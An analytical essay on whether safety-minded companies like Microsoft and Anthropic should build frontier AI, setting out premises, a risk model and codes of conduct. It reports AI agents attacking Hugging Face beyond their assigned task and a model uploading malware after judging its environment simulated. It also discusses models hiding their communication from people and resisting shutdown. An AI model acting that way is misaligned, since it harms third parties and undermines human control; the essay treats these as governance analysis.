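# The argument that safety-minded technology companies must lead frontier AI

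## Microsoft, Anthropic and the question both must answer

The responsible-incumbent argument is a defence of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence while calling it dangerous. According to this argument, a careful, well-resourced company should develop frontier AI because a less careful developer would otherwise take its place. Frontier AI means models at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and an incumbent is an established company with the money, computing power and customers to compete at that level. The label is shorthand, since companies make the case in their own words and often only in part. Microsoft and Anthropic have both said enough in public for an outsider to check their reasoning.

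Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own models. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, dated 6 November, Suleyman (2025) asked how people could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. He reported that nobody he had met, whether developer, safety researcher or policy expert, "has a reassuring answer". In the same essay, he announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, a new Microsoft group that he would lead. A reader may fairly ask why he would start this team when he knows of no reassuring answer.

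Part of his answer is that Microsoft is building something else, which he calls humanist superintelligence. This is very capable AI that tends towards specific domains such as medicine or energy, with limits on its autonomy and people in control of it. He argues that narrower systems should be less hard to contain and align. This only partly resolves the puzzle. Suleyman attributes much of the difficulty to systems that continuously improve themselves, since people would have to keep containing and aligning them for ever. Yet on the day the essay appeared, he told Axios in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and that Microsoft was pursuing it and should. His admission therefore applies to some of his own team's work.

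### Superintelligence, containment and alignment

Suleyman uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence for AI that goes far beyond it. Axios uses both terms more loosely, for systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across many fields. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, noted that no superintelligence existed and that scientists disagreed about whether current methods could produce one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about a forecast, though existing models already give some idea of the problems.

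Containment means limiting what an AI system can do and reach, whatever its goals. Alignment means making its goals and behaviour accord with human interests. For example, a misaligned system with no route to the internet can't do harm online, while a well-aligned system would do no harm there even with full access. In January 2026 Suleyman argued on X that containment has to come first, because alignment without enforceable limits amounts to asking nicely, as NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control* (2026) reported.

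Alignment and containment can fail at once. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for open-source AI developers. The agents' attacks went beyond their assigned task, a failure of alignment, and they could reach another company's systems, a failure of containment. Suleyman called the episode "remarkable" in an interview and said it had prompted AI leaders to look harder at the problem, Financial Express reported in *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*.

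### Microsoft and its contract with OpenAI

Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the laboratory that Google later bought, and then a start-up called Inflection AI. He joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI products, including the assistant Copilot. Microsoft had been a partner of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019, and Goldman and Kahn report that their agreement at the time barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research. The agreement also capped the amount of computing Microsoft could use to train any model.

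Accounts differ on how far the old agreement barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could not develop AGI on its own "using OpenAI's research", which would have left it free to try its own methods. On that narrower reading, Microsoft's absence from the frontier was partly a choice. The wording of the new deal fits the broader reading better. When OpenAI (2025) announced the revised terms on 28 October, one listed change was that Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI", alone or with third parties. A limit on computing remained only for models that Microsoft builds towards AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property before anyone has declared AGI, and OpenAI described that limit as far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. Suleyman's essay followed nine days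 later.

The October deal left Microsoft with a stake of roughly 27 per cent in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft later announced an amendment under which its licence still runs to 2032 but other companies may hold one too. Microsoft therefore did not need its own frontier models to sell frontier AI, and it has had to give other reasons for building them, including self-sufficiency.

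Microsoft started from behind. Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. Until then, Microsoft had made smaller language models and tools for images and voice. By September 2026, the website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) listed a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and a programming model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Microsoft advertises MAI-Thinking-1's reasoning as "competitive" and its price as mid-weight, which suggests that the model is in contention but not ahead. Microsoft therefore needs the responsible-incumbent argument to justify joining the frontier, while Anthropic needs it to justify staying there.

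### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was founded in 2021, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined OpenAI in 2016 and became vice president of research. He left with several other researchers, and You On AI's *Dario Amodei*, a short online profile, attributes the departure to concern about the gap between what frontier developers said about safety and what they did. Amodei founded Anthropic with six others, including his sister Daniela Amodei, who is its president. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit.

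Anthropic faces the same puzzle as Microsoft, and its staff describe the danger more bluntly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as writing in September 2026 that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 per cent. When Herrera (2026), in *'Now's the time' for top labs to coordinate on safety*, asked Suleyman about the estimate, he dismissed it as "not really a helpful frame". Also in September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Hubinger and Coxon agreed that AI might end humanity, but Coxon left while Hubinger went on working at a company that builds it, so believing in the danger evidently does not settle what to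 do about it.

### The reply

In short, the companies reply that advanced AI will arrive whether or not any one careful company takes part. If that company leaves the frontier, they argue, a less careful developer will take its place and the world will be in more danger.

Amodei has pointed to both rival companies and rival states as the less careful developer. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human*, quotes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei accused some AI companies of "disturbing negligence" over sexualised images of children and doubted that they would deal any better with models that act on their own. He also wrote that building carefully is in real tension with democratic nations' need to stay ahead of authoritarian ones. At the World Economic Forum that month, he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, considered slowing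 down but said they could not because of "geopolitical adversaries", according to Hindustan Times' *Dario Amodei doubles down on AI risks, and calls out the industry*. Suleyman has written of a collective action problem in which less safe models may develop faster, and has called acceleration critical for the West, but he did not say in either remark that Microsoft builds AI because someone worse would.

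The rival company and the rival state need separate treatment, because a company could be right about one and wrong about the other. A negligent American company answers to the same legislature and courts as Microsoft and Anthropic. A law could therefore restrain it, and a company worried about it could lobby for that law, but American law does not restrain a laboratory in China.

The reply often comes with a separate argument about AI's benefits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a decision not to build would either deprive people of the good that AI can do or leave the technology to "authoritarian powers". Only the second concern depends on who would build AI instead. If AI will cure diseases, that is a reason to build it even if every other developer is cautious, but it is not a reason for this company in particular to build it.

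### Two listed companies that want a slower race

Microsoft has been a public company for four decades. Anthropic became one on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which overlooks Microsoft and Alphabet, where frontier AI is one business among several. Anthropic sold the shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50. They closed at about $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), which put the company's value at roughly $1.3 trillion based on the shares outstanding and $1.8 trillion including every share it may yet have to issue.

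The sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement brought in $26 billion more. Microsoft bought shares in that placement. A year earlier, it had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, as Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reported. Microsoft therefore has money in two of the developers whose work it is trying to match, which complicates any claim that the frontier would be in bad hands without it.

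Outside shareholders do not have the votes to make Anthropic go faster. According to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026), the seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. The pressure to go faster comes from the company's finances. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 per cent more than in the second, and made an operating loss of $567 million. It has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which is some 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. It can easily cover the $69.8 billion due within twelve months from its cash, but most of the rest will have to come from growth or from new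 investors and lenders.

Both companies were meanwhile asking for restraint. On 12 September, two months before the listing, Amodei wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He distinguished this pacing from a halt. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. His condition was that no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies.

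Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered the next day. He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and said that AI which does not help humanity and stay under human control is "not worth pursuing", according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. On the Monday Suleyman told Herrera that it was time for coordination, by which he meant disclosing to responsible third parties how capable a company's models are. Suleyman was asking for less than Amodei, since a company can disclose this without slowing down. A year earlier he had told Axios "We are accelerationists", though he wanted constraints even then, and Microsoft still plans to accelerate. The same Monday it published a draft code of conduct for its models, and ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that one consultation question was how to "continue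 to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints.

Both companies are still developing AI. Anthropic said in its filing for the listing that each new version of Claude directly accelerates development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. In late November Amodei conceded that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, but did not say what they should be.

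Critics see self-interest in the calls for a slowdown. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the man asking for a slower race is leading it and was preparing to sell shares when he asked. A slowdown that bound everyone equally would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. But this suspicion has little bearing on whether the proposal is sound, and Suleyman, whose models trail, told CNBC that he did not think the calls were self-interested.

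In November, Amodei (2026) returned in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to the question of whether to work in the field at all, which he recalls asking himself years ago. He came to think that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, so one has to ask how to build AI as well as whether to. In his view, the "how" matters enormously when "a sizable number of actors" can build it. Much of the argument depends on those other actors, because without them a company that doubted it could build AI safely could simply wait.

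## The argument set out in five premises

Since companies seldom make the whole responsible-incumbent argument at once, anyone who wants to test it has to assemble it first. Made as strong as possible, it has five premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this company builds it.
2. If the company stays out, a less careful developer will take its place.
3. The company is more careful than whoever would take its place, and will remain so.
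4. A developer must be at the frontier to do useful safety research and to change what rivals and governments do.
5. No other course open to the company would do better.

If all five are true, the company should develop AI at the frontier.

One premise is that powerful AI is coming anyway. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". The argument needs only the weaker claim that one company's withdrawal would not stop powerful AI, even if governments acting together could. The difference affects what a company should do, because if governments could stop or slow the technology, a company that fears it has good reason to ask them to.

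Powerful AI might also arrive without a less careful developer gaining from the company's absence, for instance if the company's researchers and customers went to an equally careful one. The replacement premise is therefore a separate claim. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, defended it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He expects that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit. He also thinks that if everyone who considers AI very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining players would pick up the investment and much of the talent. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and says he is not a neutral party. He also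 grants that if all those people had stayed away ten years earlier, AI would have slowed much more, though still only moderately, so how far the premise holds may depend on the date.

The care premise covers a company's future conduct as well as its present conduct. A company's record is evidence about the present, but the argument is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, and the company may have to build them under more commercial pressure than it faces now.

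On the influence premise, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a frontier company can reduce risk in three ways. It can make safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, attract recruits by being responsible and so push competitors to match it, and study powerful models up close and share its findings publicly. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, adds others, including advocacy for the right kind of regulation. Joe Carlsmith studied AI risk for years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He claims only that frontier companies are "uniquely and/or unusually well-positioned" to do these things. This is weaker than saying that nobody else can, but it still supports the premise if the advantage is large enough. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do these things when the commercial cost would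 be high.

Without the premise that no other course does better, the other premises would show only that taking part is better than doing nothing. Carlsmith feels worse about an imagined world without Anthropic than about the present one, but he points out that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would do instead, which might be safety research at a non-profit, work for a regulator or campaigning for a halt.

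### Three claims the argument can do without

In his November essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely. As in his September essay, only the worry about authoritarian states belongs to the responsible-incumbent argument.

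In the same passage, Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. The replacement and care premises give it no reason to stop, because a company whose AI was dangerous, but less dangerous than its rivals', could still lower the total risk by competing. His promise must therefore rest on a further principle, that a company should not impose more than a certain level of danger on people, however bad its rivals are.

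Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence is that someone else may develop it anyway. He does not believe that the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk, and he thinks that even a selfish person who cared only about the near future would probably do better to wait at least a few years.

A company may also want its own models for business reasons, such as lower costs or independence from a supplier. Those reasons would still hold if every rival were very cautious, but the responsible-incumbent argument would not. Carlsmith gives an example of a bad justification that uses the argument's language: others will build it anyway, and I want to be "part of the action". A company can have both kinds of reason. Its profits do not make its safety argument false, but they do give it a motive to overestimate how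 careful it is.

The argument also does not assume that regulation is useless. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to bring AI risk down to a really low level without government policy, because high assurance would require rules that everyone must follow. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. According to Common Dreams, the law Amodei outlined would require companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model and let the government block models that fail independent safety tests.

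Effective regulation would weaken the case for any particular company leading, though. If the law made every rival as careful as Anthropic, it would no longer matter much for safety which company led. A company that sincerely relies on the argument should therefore welcome such rules.

### How much risk a careful company removes

Whether taking part makes the world safer depends on how the good that a careful company does compares with the harm of adding another competitor. A short calculation makes the comparison explicit. Take catastrophe to mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and define five quantities:

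- *a* is the chance of catastrophe if a rival is first to build powerful AI.
- *b* is the chance of catastrophe if the careful company is first.
- *p* is the chance that the careful company is first, if it competes.
- *d* is the risk that an extra competitor adds for everyone.
- *i* is the amount by which the company's influence cuts the risk from rivals.

If the company stays out, a rival will be first and the chance of catastrophe is *a*. If the company competes, it is first with probability *p*, and the chance of catastrophe is then *b*. Otherwise a rival is first, but the company's influence has cut the danger from that rival to *a* − *i*. The extra competitor adds *d* in either case. The total risk if the company takes part is therefore:

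*pb* + (1 − *p*)(*a* − *i*) + *d*

Taking part makes the world safer only if this total is less than *a*. Multiplying out the brackets gives:

*pb* + *a* − *pa* − (1 − *p*)*i* + *d* < *a*

Subtracting *a* from both sides and rearranging gives the condition:

*p*(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*i* > *d*

The company removes *p*(*a* − *b*) of risk by winning in place of a more dangerous rival and (1 − *p*)*i* by making a winning rival safer. The sum of these reductions has to exceed the risk the company adds by competing.

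Suppose that *a* is 30 per cent, *b* is 15 per cent and *p* is 20 per cent. If the company has no influence on rivals, the risk before counting *d* is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 30, or 27 per cent. Taking part then lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, so it helps only if *d* is below 3 points. If the company's influence also cuts the risk from rivals by 2 points, the risk before counting *d* falls to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 28, or 25.4 per cent, and the limit on *d* rises to 4.6 points.

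These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured any of the quantities. The 15 and 30 per cent come from an online forum discussion of Anthropic, where a participant offered them as beliefs that someone at the company might hold. When another participant objected that the company might not be first, the one who had offered the figures agreed that its net effect was not simply the difference between them. A company in a race between five equal competitors would have a *p* of 20 per cent, and Karnofsky's interviewer at 80,000 Hours spoke of "maybe five top players". If builders can change the size of the danger, as Amodei argues, *b* is partly under the company's control, but the company still has to estimate it.

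The figure for *b* also has to include the risk that remains after the careful company is first, since rivals may go on building. Suppose the 15 per cent covers only the company's own system, and later systems bring a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if the world survives the first. The full figure for *b* is then 15 + 0.85 × 10, or 23.5 per cent. If the 30 per cent for *a* already includes later systems, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 6.5, and the gain from winning falls from 3 points to 1.3.

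### The risk of an extra competitor

An extra competitor can add risk by making others less careful. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each competitor chooses how much safety to build in. A firm that cuts safety has a better chance of winning, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. A new competitor can also speed up development. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), faster development reduces the chance of solving the main technical safety problems, all else being equal.

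Amodei also puts a high value on time. In his September essay, he wrote that if slowing down gave researchers even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, it could greatly reduce the risk. If, for illustration, two more years would cut the risk from 30 per cent to 20, each month would reduce it by about 0.4 points. A company that brought critical models forward by a little over seven months would then cancel the 3-point gain in the example, and one with 2 points of influence could bring them forward by eleven months before it did more harm than good.

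It is hard to tell how much Anthropic has sped up the field. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. This is evidence about Anthropic's own speed, but other developers might have reached the same point almost as soon without it. If Karnofsky is right that most rivals will race regardless, *d* is small and the replacement premise is more likely to be true. If rivals instead speed up and slow down in response to one another, *d* is larger and staying out would achieve more.

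### Changing one number at a time

The table starts from the example with 2 points of influence and changes one input in each row.

| Change | Highest *d* at which taking part still helps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 points |
| The company is less careful (*b* = 25 per cent) | 2.6 points |
| The company is no more careful than its rivals (*b* = 30 per cent) | 1.6 points |
| The company is less likely to be first (*p* = 10 per cent) | 3.3 points |
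| The company has no influence (*i* = 0) | 3.0 points |
| The company has more influence (*i* = 5 points) | 7.0 points |

A point of influence counts for more than a point of care because the company will probably not be first. Making its own AI one percentage point safer raises the limit on *d* by only 0.2 points, while making its rivals' AI one point safer raises it by 0.8. Cutting the danger from every rival's AI from 30 per cent to 26.25 would raise the limit as much as making the company's own AI half as dangerous as theirs. When *p* is only 5 per cent, a point of influence is worth nineteen times as much as a point of care. The argument for a company that is likely to lose the race therefore depends mostly on the influence premise.

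The idea that it matters who wins still depends on the care premise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI in which a catastrophe imposes the same loss on winners and losers. That loss cancels out when each player decides whether to wait or deploy, so even an enormous catastrophe deters no one. In the responsible-incumbent argument, the loss does not cancel out, because the chance of catastrophe depends on which developer is first. If *a* and *b* are equal, that difference disappears and only influence is left to justify competing.

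*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race for AI supremacy in which developers that follow safety procedures have higher costs and advance more slowly than those that ignore them. By that reasoning, a careful company should have a lower chance of being first than an equal share. It could raise its chance by relaxing its standards, but it might gain nothing. For example, if *p* rose from 20 to 30 per cent and *b* rose from 15 to 20, the gain from winning would still be 3 points.

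The value of *a* depends on which rivals the company would displace. If a new entrant takes its researchers and customers mainly from its most careful rival, the gain from winning should be calculated using that rival's value of *a*. If that value is 20 per cent, the gain falls from 3 points to 1.

The calculation so far assumes that the company's staff would do nothing useful if it stayed out. If they could lower the risk by 2 points from outside, the risk would be 28 per cent instead of 30 if the company stayed out, and the limit on *d* would fall from 4.6 points to 2.6. The claim that no other course does better therefore needs checking even if a company is right about its rivals, its own care and its influence.

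### Taking part and leading

The five premises support taking part at the frontier, but they do not show that a company should try to lead it. Leading raises *p* and perhaps *i*, but it probably also raises *d*, and the extra benefit has to outweigh the extra risk. Suppose leading doubled *p* to 40 per cent and left *i* at 2 points. The limit on *d* would rise from 4.6 points to 7.2, so the limit on the risk that leading adds, beyond what taking part adds, would be 2.6 points. If *b* were 25 per cent instead of 15, the same doubling would reduce that limit to 0.6 points.

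There is reason to expect a leader to add more risk than a follower. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more capable firm passes what safety knowledge can handle, and its likelihood depends on how far past that point the firm is. The less capable firm has no direct effect on the danger, so in this model a company that stays second adds little to *d*. It can still add some indirectly. In one pattern of play, the leader races to a chosen distance past the safety threshold and then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up, so a follower that closes the gap quickly can shorten the pause.

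The same model also supports leading. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so that firm can reduce it by pausing, while a careful company in second place could stop altogether without making anyone safer at that moment. Fudenberg and Koh find that whether a leader does pause depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome, and when it is high, pacing is. In between, either can happen. But both firms in the model understand the danger, whereas Karnofsky complains that many real competitors do not believe in it. The model also fixes the rate of safety progress, so it cannot help estimate how much a company's safety research is worth.

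A lead might also bring influence, but the people who favour Anthropic's strategy differ on how much. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company is in a much better position to reduce risk in the ways he listed if it has "the most powerful and/or most popular models". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has conceded that a company can run a race to the top from second or joint first place. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He does not think the second race makes up for the first, because he finds even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

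A company that stays ahead by refusing to slow down may also lose some of the benefit of its safety research. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model from Carlsmith in which research extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, and evaluations track how close the frontier is to the limit of that range. Much safety research consists of such evaluations, which lose much of their value if developers will not hold back when the results are bad.

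Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Common Dreams reported. If Anthropic is ahead, a company in second place could not usefully make the same delay. At the illustrative rate of 10 points for two years, six weeks would add a little over half a point, and only if no rival overtook Anthropic in the meantime.

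## Microsoft's reasons for building its own frontier models

Microsoft is trying to catch up with the leading developers, so its chance of being first to powerful AI is probably small. By the calculation above, a company in that position has to rest most of its case on influence. Suleyman argued for something close to the influence premise before he joined Microsoft. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book about AI and biotechnology written with Michael Bhaskar, he argued that critics of a technology should also help to build it, because builders, unlike commentators, can change its course from within.

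That advice is broader than the influence premise, because critics could follow it by writing safety tests or designing containment for other people's models, without training a frontier model. It is also only one of the book's ten steps, which include outside audits, treaties, and using control of scarce inputs such as advanced chips to buy time. Suleyman was running Inflection AI when the book was published, so the book reflects his views but does not commit Microsoft to them.

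### Humanist superintelligence as a reason to build

In the November 2025 essay announcing his team, Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI". The responsible-incumbent argument needs something like a race, or at least a rival who would reach AGI instead. Most of the essay is about other things, such as what AI could do for medicine, energy and everyday life. As with Amodei's hopes for curing disease, these benefits are not a reason for Microsoft in particular to build it.

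His main example does not require a Microsoft frontier model. A system called MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of the New England Journal of Medicine's diagnostic puzzles, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, software that directs other models through a task, and Microsoft's researchers got their best result when it directed an OpenAI model.

The essay does support the care premise. Suleyman commits his team to putting humans first and speeding up innovation, "but in that order", which he says means avoiding harm and then accelerating. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying that to accelerate at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Suleyman also accepted that Microsoft would have to give up some capability to keep people in control. For example, models can pass information to one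 another as long strings of numbers that people cannot read, but he wants them to use language that people can follow. The team was new, though, so it had no record of keeping these commitments.

Suleyman comes closest to the replacement premise when he describes a collective action problem, in which less safe models may be able to develop faster and operate more freely. He concludes that companies and governments need to coordinate, though someone could also reason from this problem that careful companies must keep up or the careless ones will win. The problem also hurts Microsoft's own prospects, because a careful company is less likely to be first if unsafe developers move faster.

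He seems to expect powerful AI to arrive. He writes of "the coming wave of superintelligence" and says that every laboratory, start-up and government will have to keep working on containment, with "bad actors" posing a further threat. But he also wants people to explore paths "both towards and away from superintelligence", so he does not treat its arrival as settled.

Another reason humanist superintelligence fits the argument awkwardly is that selling a hospital a medical system does not stop a rival from building an unlimited superintelligence. If Microsoft built only narrow systems, it would have no chance of being first to the dangerous kind, and the condition in the calculation would reduce to *i* > *d*. Microsoft's influence on its rivals would then have to outweigh the risk it added by competing. That risk might be small, since a company that sells narrow systems gives its rivals less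 reason to hurry, but the influence would have to come from showing that the safer kind of AI works and that customers want it.

Microsoft may not keep to narrow systems. MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model for complex problems in general, and Suleyman has said that Microsoft should pursue recursive self-improvement. As Microsoft gets closer to building general systems, it can hope to displace a worse rival more fully, but its claim to be building something safer gets weaker.

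### The pledge to stop and the business case

In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop work on a system that could "run away from us". He conceded in the same interview that treating containment and alignment as red lines was still "novel" in the industry, as NDTV Profit reported. This implies that other developers had not drawn those lines, so it supports the care premise better than a promise about Microsoft alone would.

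Suleyman gives a business reason about as often, which is that Microsoft should be "self-sufficient" in AI. The company announced seven of its own models at its Build developer conference in June 2026. The page that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also advertises some of the company's current models, with commercial selling points such as accurate transcription, cheaper image generation and a programming model built into Microsoft's developer tools. Even a good transcription model gives Microsoft no influence over how OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory trains its most capable systems.

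Self-sufficiency is a business reason and supports none of the five premises. Nadella recommends the same independence to other companies, writing in a post of 13 September 2026 that every organisation should be able to improve its own AI "without becoming dependent on any one model provider". The Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella backs need for evaluators for AI systems* (2026) quotes the post at length.

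Microsoft's commercial interests may still favor safety. Albergotti argues that unpredictable AI is a commercial problem for Microsoft as well as a danger, because a business can't hand critical work to software that needs constant watching. He thinks Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. This gives Microsoft a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on good intentions. That reason is limited, because customers will pay for an assistant that doesn't delete their files but have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including people who bought nothing.

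### The code of conduct

Microsoft published its draft code of conduct on 14 September 2026, after working on it for five or six months. The 37-page code covers the models that Microsoft AI develops itself. Suleyman described it as a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. He said Microsoft would take comments for six weeks and then use the code in training.

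Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* summarises the code's order of command. Absolute Constraints come first and cover matters such as weapons capable of mass harm, child safety and large-scale manipulation. Next come the policies of the operator, the business that deploys the model, and then the preferences of the individual user. If a bank deploys a model and tells it not to recommend particular shares, a customer cannot overrule the bank, and neither can overrule a constraint.

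Other rules protect human control. A model must not resist correction or shutdown, expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from the people who review it. If it can complete a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did the reverse, and Suleyman told Reuters that the break-in was "a warning shot". According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), Microsoft also bars models from reasoning or communicating with other AI agents in ways that people cannot readily understand.

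Microsoft plans to test models against the code, starting with 15 basic behaviours. It breaks each behaviour into smaller traits so that evaluators can score a response. In one scenario, a user tells the model to halt a file transfer. The model should stop without undoing completed steps on its own initiative, presumably because that would be a further action nobody had asked for. In another, the model should decline to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user.

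So far, these tests provide little evidence about dangerous systems. The published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft generated with MAI-Thinking-1, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked on their own, in large numbers and over several days. Microsoft also acknowledges that many of the behaviours can conflict with one another and that it does not yet know the right way to measure human wellbeing. It has not used the code to train its current models. Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) that the code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, so it isn't evidence of how carefully Microsoft built the models it sells now.

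Training a model to follow a code is a form of alignment. By Suleyman's own distinction, Microsoft still depends on the cooperation of a model trained to accept shutdown, unless something outside the model can shut it down. Anthropic's experience suggests that he is right to worry. Its constitution for Claude includes absolute prohibitions too, yet Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model uploaded malware to a public software library after wrongly concluding that the internet it was using was simulated. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's in-house think tank, told an audience at Harvard that he could not say Claude would follow the constitution every time.

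Microsoft has safeguards besides the code. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it commits to modelling how particular high-risk capabilities could threaten national security or public safety and to using the results to guide its testing. It says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) that it has strengthened its pre-release reviews. Both are the company's own accounts, and neither makes the comparison with rivals that the care premise requires.

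Suleyman compares Microsoft with Anthropic on whether AI models might deserve welfare or rights. Microsoft's code states that its models are not conscious and rejects the idea that they might, while Anthropic's constitution leaves Claude's moral status open. He told Reuters that Claude would be much harder to control or switch off if its training suggested that it had a claim to welfare, according to Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* (2026). If he is right, Microsoft's models would be easier to control in that respect. But he also credited Anthropic with "seriousness and good faith" and said that everyone was working towards the same aim. If Microsoft stayed out and Anthropic gained most of its researchers and customers, the loss of safety would, by Suleyman's own account, result from a single mistake in how Anthropic trains Claude.

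The code's rules on stopping apply to a model that is working on a task or facing shutdown. They don't address whether Microsoft should stop building a model. Microsoft says it rejects the race to an all-purpose superintelligence that could escape these safeguards, and that it may accept less generality, autonomy or capability as a result. This is a promise to build something different, which Microsoft could keep while developing more capable models every year.

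### Nadella on containment

In his September post, Nadella gave a reason for Microsoft to take part that doesn't depend on its being more careful than others. He wrote that governance "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and that both closed and open-source models should thrive. Another strong developer helps prevent a few companies from dominating. In the calculation above, however, an additional competitor is a disadvantage. Two people who agree about how careful Microsoft is will therefore disagree about its entry if one mainly fears concentrated power and the other mainly fears a race.

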